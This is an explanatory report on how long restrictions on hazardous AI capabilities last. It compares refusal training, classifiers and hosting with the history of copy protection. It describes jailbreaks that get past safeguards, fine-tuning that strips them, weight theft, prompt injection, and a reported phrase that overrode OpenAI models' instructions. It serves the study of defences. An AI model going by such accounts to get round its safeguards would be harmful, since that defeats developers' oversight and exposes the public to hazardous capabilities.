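# How durable are access restrictions on capabilities a model already has

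## Locking a capability, removing it, and measuring how long a lock lasts

An access restriction leaves a capability in an AI model but limits who can use it, or for what. A capability here means something the model can do when nothing holds it back, whether or not it ordinarily does it. Some capabilities of current models are hazardous, such as skill at breaking into computers and knowledge of what makes a pathogen dangerous. Developers often keep these capabilities and try to control access to them, because the people who defend a network need much the same skill as the people who attack it. Film and software companies faced a similar problem with copy protection. It is still unclear how long such control can last in AI.

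In June 2026 the US developer Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, meaning technical access restrictions. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 therefore has that ability too, and its safeguards keep the public from using it.

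### Where a capability comes from, and why refusal leaves it in place

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. If the data includes virology papers, the network learns some virology because that helps it predict them, even if nobody meant to teach it the subject.

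Post-training comes next. It adds skill, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, and it shapes behaviour. Refusal training is one way to shape behaviour. The developer adjusts the model's weights through training until it reliably declines certain requests.

That training scores only the answer, so a model that knows the virology but declines to share it gets the same score as one that has lost the knowledge. Nothing in the procedure, therefore, removes the knowledge. Other parts of training help preserve it, because the developer still rewards good answers to harmless biology questions that draw on the same knowledge.

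The most direct evidence that the capability survives refusal training comes from jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with leading companies to attack their safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, jailbreaks extracted forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. If refusal training had destroyed the knowledge, those answers should have been poor.

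The "superficial alignment hypothesis", a more general version of this idea, holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pre-training and that later training mostly brings it to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis testable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. For a task T and a target score δ, they define the complexity C(T_δ) as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score, and C(T_δ | θ) as the length of the shortest program that reaches it using a model's weights, θ. The first length minus the second is the amount of information about the task that the model already contains. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so the researchers wrote real programs, whose lengths serve as upper bounds. On some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to adapt a model to strong performance.

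If so little information can bring a capability out, then a restriction that merely suppresses the capability may need only a small change to reverse it. This is an inference, and it warrants some caution. The tasks were school mathematics, translation and following instructions, none of them hazardous. Models fresh from pre-training often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training shortened these programs by several orders of magnitude, so post-training does much to make capabilities easier to bring out. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that in some models post-training altered early layers and reduced the information available at the point of answering. Bengio and colleagues add that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training. Hacking draws on programming skill, which developers now train at that stage too, so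 post-training does more than shape how a model uses knowledge it already has. The narrower claim, that refusal training can leave a capability intact, does not depend on the hypothesis.

### Restricting, removing and withholding

Developers can restrict a capability by training the model to refuse requests, by allowing only vetted customers to use the model, or by adding a classifier, a separate automated check that scans requests, answers or the model's internal activity and blocks what it flags as harmful. None of these removes the capability from the model, so someone who gets past them can still use it.

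Removing a capability means producing a model that lacks it, either by leaving hazardous material out of the training data (data filtering) or by trying to train the knowledge out of a finished model (unlearning). The main attraction of filtering is that a user cannot reactivate what the model never learned, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, may teach the model the missing material, and a filtered model can still work with hazardous information that a user supplies. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight models of proteins, though not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

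A developer can also withhold the model, which leaves the capability in place but gives outsiders no access. Withholding may be temporary or partial. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, withholding it from the public while restricting the partners' access. The company then widened access and finally released the weights.

Withholding can end without the developer's consent. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model and need not keep any of its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Somebody else may also build an equally capable model and release it. AISI estimated in July 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed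 models released four to seven months earlier. This gap matters for restrictions too, because a safeguard that holds for two years may protect very little in the second year if anyone can by then download a comparable model without it.

### What an outsider can touch

A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and users can only send requests and see the answers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and alter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe how much of a developer's control depends on the model being hosted in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

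| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Users choose them, and the developer can monitor them | Users choose them, unobserved |
| Classifiers outside the model | They run on the host's servers, out of users' reach | Users can switch them off |
| Weights | Out of reach, barring theft or a fine-tuning service | Anyone can alter them |
| Banning a user | Possible | Impossible |
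| Repair after a break | The developer changes the system for everybody | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain |

The boundary is less sharp than it looks in the table. Some developers sell customers the ability to fine-tune a hosted model without seeing its weights, and researchers have undone safeguards this way. A developer can also publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but cannot take them back.

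With open weights, the skill of the average user hardly matters. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and observe that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The relevant measure is tamper resistance, the effort needed to undo a safeguard by altering the weights. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious.

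### How to measure durability

A restriction's hold time is how long it lasts before its first known break. The most obvious way to measure it is to count the days from release to the first public report of a break. Outsiders can do this, and the count is useful for estimating how long defenders have to prepare. However, the count also depends on how many people tried to break the restriction and whether those who succeeded told anyone.

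Measuring effort avoids part of that problem. AISI measures the time an expert needs to find a working attack, which has ranged from minutes to many hours. The experts are few and unusually skilled, and AISI expects novices to take far longer, so there is no fixed rate for converting expert hours into a typical attacker's hours.

Another way to measure a lock's durability is the money needed to break it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the research nonprofit's toolkit, which automatically recombines the components of known jailbreaks and tries them in bulk. The score is the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably, and it varied more than a hundredfold across the models tested. A single price makes models easy to compare, but it is the price for an attacker with that toolkit, and a better toolkit would lower it.

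These units don't measure how much a jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by breadth. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests that were probably harmless but that the classifier blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unblocks some specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers fear this kind most because causing serious harm usually takes several steps, and an attacker needs help with each. Organisations define "universal" differently. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while AISI refers to attacks that work "across a range of malicious requests". A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little without the testers' definition.

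The developer of a hosted model may be able to block a newly reported method of breaking the lock within days, which makes the break temporary. The break may be permanent if it exploits something fundamental or if the model's weights are public. In Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks in the cyber domain, the lack of any near-term fix is a reason to raise the rating.

An invented case shows how far these measures can diverge. A company hosts a model for chemistry students and adds a classifier that blocks questions about chemical weapons. Fourteen months pass without a reported break. The company then hires two testers, who need six hours and $90 of computing to find one reusable jailbreak, which gets the model to answer 88 of their 100 test requests. Engineers retrain the classifier, and three days later the jailbreak no longer works. The safeguard scores very well on time without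 a reported break, most likely because hardly anyone had tried to attack it. It scores badly on the expert time and money needed to break it, and on the share of requests the jailbreak opened. It scores well on speed of repair, but only because the company hosted the model.

### Unbroken safeguards and harmless breaks

Safeguards that have held up in testing may still fail later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours before launch attacking the model's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. The company still thinks it likely that someone eventually will. It says it aims to keep jailbreaks narrow, ensure that any universal ones require extensive resources, and catch jailbreaks quickly.

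Suppose that every hour of expert attack has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, and that testers spend 3,000 hours without finding one. A standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) then gives 95 percent confidence only that the chance is below about one in 1,000 per hour. If the true chance were one in 1,000, a thousand equally skilled outsiders working for one hour each would have, between them, about a 63 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Assuming a constant chance probably overstates the safeguard's strength, because attackers learn from one another. For this reason, AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) advises developers to reassess safeguards regularly, even those that were strong enough at launch.

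Testers also choose what to attack. FAR.AI says its toolkit's failure to break some models is "not a certificate of safety", and reports that an expert's involvement increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some of the weaker models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI describes models that look robust in the developer's own published safety tests but produce offensive output soon after release, because the developer had focused on guarding a few dangerous subjects and the public tried others.

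When testers get a model to comply, they show that the safeguard failed. How much the failure matters also depends on whether the answer was correct, whether a novice could have used it, and whether it was already easy to find elsewhere. AISI attaches a similar warning to its own results. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It later tested a range of other models, including much weaker ones, and found that every one could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but testing other models is the right way to check whether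 the capability was already available elsewhere.

Anthropic's draft scale gives a jailbreak a score of zero if it gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, however cleverly it works. The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

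A lack of reported harm is weak reassurance, especially for open-weight models. The host of a model can search its records for signs of misuse, and Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days partly for that purpose. Tse and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer see what anyone does with them.

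## How long copy protection lasted, and why

Copy protection has a much longer public record than any AI safeguard. Software companies began locking their products in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when cheap personal computers created a mass market. Film and game companies followed, and outsiders have been publishing ways to break the locks ever since. Some locks lasted hours, and one lasted more than twelve years. Why they varied so much is relevant to how long an access restriction on an AI model might last.

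### The customer holds the key

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that controls what customers can do with a film, song, book or program after they have paid for it. Anderson (2020) describes the usual method in *Copyright and DRM*. The seller encrypts the file, so a copy is useless without the key. A separate licence lists what the customer may do with the file and contains the file's key, encrypted under a second key unique to the customer. The player on the customer's machine decrypts the file, and the seller relies on the player to enforce the licence's limits.

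Encryption normally protects a message from outsiders, but in digital rights management (DRM) the seller uses it to restrict the recipient. To play a film, the customer's machine must at some point hold both the key and the unlocked film, so a designer can make the key hard to find but can't leave it out.

Makers of early PC software tried several ways to prevent copying. Some sold a dongle, a small device that plugged into the computer and that the program checked for. Others marked the original disk in a way that ordinary copying didn't reproduce, or tied the program to the particular combination of parts in one machine. Anderson recalls that hobbyists removed these checks for sport and competed to publish unprotected versions as soon as possible after launch. Even paying customers often got the unprotected versions, which were easier to back up and often more reliable.

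Copy protection did work when vendors kept an essential part of the program where customers couldn't copy it, such as on a server or inside a dongle that did part of the computing. Anderson thinks the industry learned that amateurs will eventually break any scheme without such a part. By the early 2010s, much of the industry was selling software by subscription and running some or all of it on its own servers, so copy protection was no longer a problem for those products. A hosted AI model is similar because it also runs on the provider's servers.

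### Nine systems and their first breaks

| System | Launch | First public break | Where the secret sat | Could the maker repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy checks in early PC software | Late 1970s and 1980s | Often soon after each product's launch | In the program or on its disk | Only in the next release |
| Satellite pay-TV smartcards (Sky, UK) | About 1990 | Early 1990s | In a card in the customer's decoder | Yes, by sending out new cards |
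| CSS, the encryption on DVDs | 1996 | 1999 | In every player | No, because existing discs and players had to keep working |
| HDCP, which encrypts video on its way to a screen | 2000 | 2010, when the master key became public | In every device and screen | Not in version 1; version 2 has a new design |
| AACS, the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs | 2006 | 2006 | In every player | Partly: new discs can shut out an exposed key, but old discs stay open |
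| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | In the console | Partly, through software updates |
| iPhone, limits on outside software | 2007 | 2007 | In the phone | Usually, but not a flaw found in 2019 in the permanent start-up code of older models |
| Xbox One | 2013 | 2026, for the hardware | In the console's chip | No |
| Denuvo, for PC games | 2014 | Game by game, then a general bypass in late 2025 | In the game on the customer's PC | Its owner is trying |

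The table lists famous systems, several of which are famous because they failed, so it doesn't show how long the average system lasts. A first break also doesn't mean that every customer could soon use it. Newer versions of HDCP and AACS are still in use.

One scheme failed before it went on sale. In September 2000 the music industry's Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) invited the public to attack its four candidate watermarks, inaudible marks meant to make players reject copied songs. Within weeks a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten reported defeating all four.

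The Xbox One's copy protection held up best. Software could start only with a valid cryptographic signature, which a separate security processor checked at each stage, according to TechSpot. Numerous attempts to break the protection failed for over a decade, as TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) recounts. Pure Xbox (2026) contrasts this with consoles such as Sony's handheld PSP, which hackers broke into while it was still on sale. In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public, reproducible break of the Xbox One's hardware defences. Microsoft can't patch the flaw because it is in code fixed permanently in the chip. But the break works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use, according to TweakTown. Microsoft had also largely replaced the console by then, so the protection had lasted longer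 than it was commercially needed.

### What twelve weeks are worth

Denuvo gives the clearest measure of what a temporary lock is worth. Publishers add it to PC games to stop people from altering the program and removing its copy protection. tbreak dates its launch to 2014, with the football game *FIFA 15*. For years crackers had to defeat it separately in each game, so researchers can compare games that lost their protection early with games that kept it for a long time.

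William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, an online game shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, comparing sales before and after a crack appeared. Most publishers keep their sales figures private, so Volckmann estimated relative sales from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

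Once a crack was out, a game lost about 19 percent of its revenue in each following week, on average. A game cracked in its first week earned about 20 percent less in total than it would have with its protection intact. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a crack after six weeks cost a game about 5 percent of its revenue, and a crack after twelve weeks cost it close to nothing.

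These figures fit together because games sell mostly at launch. If a crack removes about 19 percent of whatever revenue is still to come, the total loss is

total loss ≈ 0.19 × share of revenue still to come.

A loss of 5 percent at six weeks implies that roughly a quarter of the revenue was still to come (0.05 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.26). At twelve weeks, almost none was left. For a game that would have earned $10 million uncracked, copy protection that lasted six weeks instead of failing immediately would have saved about $1.5 million. Another six weeks of protection would have saved about $500,000 more, and ten years beyond that would have added almost nothing.

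Press accounts describe the overall benefit slightly differently. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* reports that Denuvo protects a mean of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent of total revenue. heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* gives the same two numbers as the drop in revenue over the first twelve weeks. The two measures are roughly equivalent because nearly all the revenue arrives in those weeks.

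Crackers might have first targeted games that were about to fade anyway, in which case the study would overstate the crack's effect. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked sooner, heise reports, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Reviews and player counts are also imperfect stand-ins for sales. Some players have long complained that Denuvo slows their games down, but the study can't show how many buyers stayed away because they disliked it, since every game in the sample used it.

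Publishers seem to understand that copy protection is only valuable for a while. McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, reports that Denuvo charges more the longer a game uses it, and that publishers often quietly remove it after a couple of months. KitGuru estimates that most take about a year to remove it, which is much longer than they need to keep it, going by Volckmann's figures.

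VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that pirates developed a general bypass for Denuvo in late 2025. Reports collected in HotHardware's *DRM war escalates as hackers crack Denuvo* suggest that crackers can now get past Denuvo in every single-player game it had protected, except virtual-reality titles, sometimes within hours of release. Some players refuse to use the bypass because it gives a stranger's software deep access to their computers, so Volckmann's figure of 20 percent for a first-week crack may be too high for this kind of break. Even so, publishers bought Denuvo to protect a game's first twelve weeks, and it is worth much less to them if it fails on the first day.

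Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, has confirmed that it is developing countermeasures, according to The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game*. Craig's *Denuvo reportedly adds mandatory 14-day online checks* describes one reported countermeasure, which requires some games to contact a server every two weeks. This moves part of the protection off the customer's machine but adds an inconvenience for paying customers.

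### One leaked copy serves everyone

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by four Microsoft employees (Biddle, England and colleagues), explains why such locks tend to fail. It uses "darknet" for all the ways people share copied works, from swapping disks with friends to file-sharing networks. The paper assumes that some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them if they can, and that fast connections link them. Under these assumptions, once one expert opens a lock and shares the result, everybody else can download an unlocked copy without any skill.

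A little arithmetic shows how strong the argument is. Suppose that each of N customers has the same small, independent chance p of opening the lock and sharing the work. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of a million customers has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 99.995 percent. With 100 customers, it is about 0.1 percent. Biddle and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and exclude military, industrial and personal secrets.

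Even for mass-market goods, the argument depends on how quickly and widely copies spread. Biddle and colleagues reason that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if sharing were instant and reached everyone, but that even a weak system would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because someone in each group would have to break it. Real networks fall somewhere in between.

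The same reasoning applies to methods of breaking copy protection, because they also spread. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what an attacker learns from breaking one copy is enough to break all the others, and strong if each copy has to be broken separately. DVD encryption was weak in this sense. After someone published a program that removed it, the code spread to websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts.

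Their view of the record up to 2002 was less bleak than this might suggest, because DRM systems had typically given protection for months to years. But few people had much interest in the content those systems protected, and unprotected versions were also available. DVDs were the exception. Their content was valuable, and their protection was broken very soon after compression, storage and bandwidth had improved enough for people to share films. On this account, DVD protection survived its first years largely because unprotected films were too big to share.

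Biddle and colleagues also noted that stronger copy protection makes a product less valuable to honest buyers. A song that plays only where its seller permits is worth less to them than the unprotected copy a pirate gets for free. They concluded that a seller competing with piracy would probably earn more by offering low prices and convenience than by adding security.

### Hiding a secret inside a program

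DRM would work much better if a program could hide a secret from someone who can read all of its code. Cryptographers call the attempt obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and six colleagues defined this goal precisely and proved that no method achieves it for every program.

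An obfuscator O takes a program P and returns a new program O(P), which computes the same function and isn't enormously larger or slower. Ideally O(P) would act as a "virtual black box", meaning that its code reveals nothing beyond what an attacker could learn by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. Formally, for every efficient attacker A that reads the code and answers yes (1) or no (0), there must be an efficient simulator S that can only run P on inputs of its choice and yet answers yes almost equally often:

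|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| is negligible.

The counterexample uses two small programs and two secret random 128-bit strings, α and β. Program C returns β if its input is α, and 0 for any other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only try inputs on C can't tell it from a program that always returns 0, because the chance of guessing α is one in 2^128 per attempt. But anyone who has the code of both C and D can feed C to D and get a 1, which shows that C is not that program. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because a scrambled C must still return β on α, and a scrambled D must still check for it. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

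The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but C and D are contrived, and other programs may still be possible to protect. The same paper proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one an obfuscated version came from. Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and colleagues published the first candidate construction in 2013. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction whose security is based on well-studied assumptions.

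That later work changed many cryptographers' view of what is possible, because even the weaker kind of obfuscation can hide secrets in many carefully designed programs. It did not overturn the 2001 theorem, and the constructions were far too slow for a film player or a game. They also wouldn't have prevented copying, because a customer can copy an obfuscated program whole and run it without understanding it, and even a perfectly hidden key doesn't stop someone from recording a film as it plays on the screen.

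The difference between running a program and reading its code also matters for AI, since it separates hosted models from open-weight ones. But the theorem is about hiding secrets from people who read code, and it doesn't show whether refusal training will hold.

### What the law added

The film and music industries also lobbied for laws against breaking copy protection. The United States passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, and the European Union adopted several directives. Section 1201 of the DMCA covers circumvention, so a company can sue someone for breaking copy protection even when it doesn't own the protected work. Denuvo relied on this in September 2026, when it sued an anonymous cracker called voices38 in a Californian federal court over 26 games. McNally points out that Denuvo owns none of those games and so couldn't have sued for ordinary copyright infringement.

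So far the suit has had mixed results. Voices38 replied on Reddit that "Everything will continue as normal", and released cracks for more games that weren't on Denuvo's list, according to VGC. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that by late November all of Denuvo's requests for information about the cracker's identity had failed, and that the company planned to try cryptocurrency services and internet providers next. But a separate group behind many of the general bypasses reportedly shut down within two weeks of the filing, after a member cited concern about legal action, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026).

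In earlier cases, too, legal action worked better against organisations and centralised services than against decentralised copying. Copyright owners closed the first big collections of music files fairly easily, because the universities and companies hosting them gave in to legal letters. They also effectively shut down Napster, a file-sharing service that kept its index in one central database. Decentralised networks were harder to stop. From 1988 Microsoft and its allies brought high-profile cases against large companies that tolerated unlicensed software, and Anderson thinks that after a few such suits, breaking the locks became unattractive to big firms. The DVD-cracking program still spread, although developing it was in principle a crime.

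The law has worked best against people and organisations that are easy to find and have something to lose. It probably makes copy protection last longer by leading some skilled people to stop, or to stay quiet about what they know. One side effect is that companies have also used it against people who refill printer cartridges or repair broken devices.

### Four conditions that governed hold time

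Where a system kept its secret greatly affected how long its protection lasted. Specialised hardware protected secrets better than ordinary software, and a server protected them better than either. But location can't explain all the variation. All nine systems in the table kept some essential secret in equipment or software that the customer owned, yet the iPhone's restrictions lasted less than a month and the Xbox One's hardware lasted more than twelve years.

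The next factor was whether the maker could repair the protection. Satellite broadcasters could replace their cards, and Biddle and colleagues describe systems that changed their broadcast keys every few seconds, so a stolen key soon stopped working. The DVD industry couldn't change its encryption without making millions of discs and players useless. Biddle and colleagues expected the worst mismatch with watermark detectors, because attackers would defeat the hardware within days but consumers would expect to keep it for years. Repair also can't undo past copying; for example, no update to Denuvo can recall a cracked game that people have already downloaded.

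A third condition is whether one break works for everyone, and Denuvo's history is the best evidence for it. Until late 2025, a crack for one game left the others locked, and most games went uncracked for their first twelve weeks. After the general bypass appeared, hold times reportedly fell from weeks or months to hours, even though the secret was still on the customer's PC and pirates presumably wanted new games as much as before. The Xbox One is the opposite case, because the break is difficult enough that few owners could repeat it on their own consoles.

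The last condition is how much attackers wanted to break the protection. In 1981 Anderson worked for a company whose stock-control software stopped every few months until the customer telephoned for a new password. Anyone who understood the mechanism could easily have defeated it, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who just made the call. Weak protection can last for years if nobody has a reason to attack it. A lack of motive may also partly explain why the Xbox One's protection lasted. Many players preferred the PlayStation 4, and from 2016 Microsoft let owners switch an ordinary console into a mode for running their own programs, which gave hobbyists less reason to break in.

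These conditions come from a few cases that differ in many ways, so nobody can say how much each condition contributes. Denuvo is the only case here in which one condition changed sharply while the others stayed roughly the same.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A hosted model seems to meet the first two conditions much better than a DVD does, because it stays on a server and its developer can repair it. But once the developer releases the weights, the darknet argument applies almost unchanged.

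But hosting meets less of an AI developer's need than a software company's. A company that sells software by subscription wants to keep its code private but lets customers have the output. An AI developer also wants to withhold some of the output, and users would receive forbidden answers through the same channel as permitted ones. Keeping the model on a server protects it from copying but does much less to stop somebody from getting a harmful answer by prompting it.

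Software security may be a closer comparison for that part of the problem. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares the search for jailbreaks to the search for unknown flaws in software. Developers add safety training late, to a system that wasn't designed for it, and then patch each attack as it appears. A language model also has no firm boundary between its developer's instructions and its user's text. The paper reports that for 22 months, until July 2024, one simple phrase could override the instructions given to OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI could have changed those models at any time, so a developer that can repair a fault won't necessarily do it quickly.

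They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defences, because a new attack took much less effort than a new defence. That was a fair description of the models of 2024, but it fits some later ones less well. The long search for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before its launch suggests that the balance of effort can shift in the defender's favour.

A model also has no key to steal. Anyone with a disc's key can open the whole disc every time, but refusal training produces a tendency spread across the weights, and a jailbreak may work on some requests and fail on others. Attackers therefore have no short number to publish. A cryptographer can calculate how long it would take to guess a 128-bit key, but nobody can calculate how many prompts it would take to get past a model's training, so defenders have no comparable guarantee. Theft of the weights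 is the nearest equivalent to a leaked master key.

A cracked game keeps working, but jailbreaking a hosted model yields only answers, not a copy of the model. The user must return to the developer's server for more, and the developer may notice and block the method. This helps the developer if the harm requires many answers. If one answer is enough, such as a working exploit for a widespread software flaw, people can keep copying and sharing it after the developer blocks the jailbreak.

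Game crackers compete for credit and publish at once, so the first public crack usually comes soon after the first actual one. Someone who bypasses a model's safeguards to commit a crime has good reason to keep quiet, so public reports are a less reliable guide to how long AI safeguards last than to how long copy protection on games lasts. The law may also deter such a person less than it deters a hobbyist, because someone planning a serious attack already risks a much heavier penalty than any for bypassing the safeguards.

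The largest difference between copy protection and AI safeguards is how much harm one failure can do. A game publisher would be delighted with a lock that stops 99 out of 100 would-be pirates, because each failure loses at most one sale. If a safeguard stops 99 out of 100 people seeking help with a biological weapon, the one who gets through could matter more than the other 99. Volckmann measured average losses, from which we can infer little about that kind of risk.

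Not every hazardous capability loses its value as quickly as a new game does. A lock that holds for twelve weeks protects most of the revenue a game could lose to piracy, because most sales happen in those weeks. Finding software flaws is somewhat similar, since a flaw is much less useful to attackers once defenders have fixed it, and a few months' head start can let defenders fix a great many. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't lose its value in the same way. A twelve-week delay would help only if people used the time to build defences, and vaccines and detection systems usually take far longer to develop.

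## Refusal training

Refusal training is the only safeguard inside the model itself, so every copy of the weights includes it, although fine-tuning can remove it. Developers have changed their methods considerably since 2024, and current models refuse much more reliably, but they still contain the knowledge they are trained to withhold.

### How a model learns to decline

The developer starts with example conversations, each pairing a request with the answer the developer wants. For a dangerous request, that answer might be a short refusal and an offer of safer help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report published with the model in September 2026, some of the biology examples were real conversations, some were synthetic and some mixed the two. OpenAI chose the underlying threat scenarios to cover many dangerous agents.

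A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a request x and an approved answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

The penalty L is large when the model assigns low probability to the tokens of the approved answer. After training on many examples, the model's most likely response to requests that resemble the dangerous ones in the training set is a refusal.

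Examples cover only the requests their writers thought of, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If only refusals earned points, the model would soon refuse harmless requests too, such as any question that mentioned a virus. Developers therefore also reward useful answers to harmless requests, and much of the difficulty is in deciding which requests are harmless.

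Older refusal training taught models to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. That works badly in biology and computer security, where much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can protect or harm. A model can't check why somebody is asking, and a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not. With GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI adopted a method it calls safe-completions, which grades the answer instead of the user's intent and favours the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and found GPT-5 safer, especially on dual-use requests. A "safe" response in OpenAI's newer figures can therefore be either a refusal or a general explanation that omits the dangerous detail.

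Adversarial training supplies the hard cases. An attacking model writes jailbreaks, the developer trains the target model to respond safely to the ones that worked, and the attacker looks for new ones. In principle the developer is looking for weights that keep harm low even under the worst attack a:

min over θ of [ max over a of expected harm(θ, a) ].

Nobody can search every possible attack, so the result of training a model against attacks depends on how good the attacker is. OpenAI describes training with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, mainly as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file to redirect a model that reads them. The company also used GPT-Red and similar models to write jailbreaks. As in the earlier stages, the developer has to include harmless tasks in the training, or the model learns to treat every unusual request as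 an attack.

### What the training leaves in place

OpenAI's capability tests partly show how much a model knows but declines to share. One test has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge involved in creating biological threats. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, but it lost many of its points by refusing to answer. Counting every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct raises its score to 90 percent, above the 80 percent that experts scored. The adjusted score is an upper bound, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. OpenAI reports it because the raw score could understate the capability of a model that is well trained to refuse.

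SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) has more direct evidence. SecureBio, which evaluates models for biological risk, tested several variants of Astra's successor before the public release in November. The variants shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. On a test of virology troubleshooting, four of them scored about 59 to 62 percent, compared with an expert baseline of about 22 percent. These scores exclude refused questions, so they measure what the model knows, not what a member of the public could get from it.

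SecureBio also tested a "railfree" variant, which had no biological safeguards in the model or around it. It refused nothing on a benchmark of requests for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders, and it scored about 70 percent. OpenAI could hardly have supplied this variant if its safeguards worked by removing knowledge from its models.

### Shallow refusals in the models of 2024

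In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues offered one explanation of how a model could keep dangerous knowledge and still decline to use it. They compared models before and after safety training and found that the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. This is plausible because once an answer has opened with an apology, even a model without safety training will probably continue it as a refusal. The later tokens therefore add little to the penalty that training minimizes, and training does little to change how the model produces them. As a result, most of the model's behaviour stayed close to what it was before safety training.

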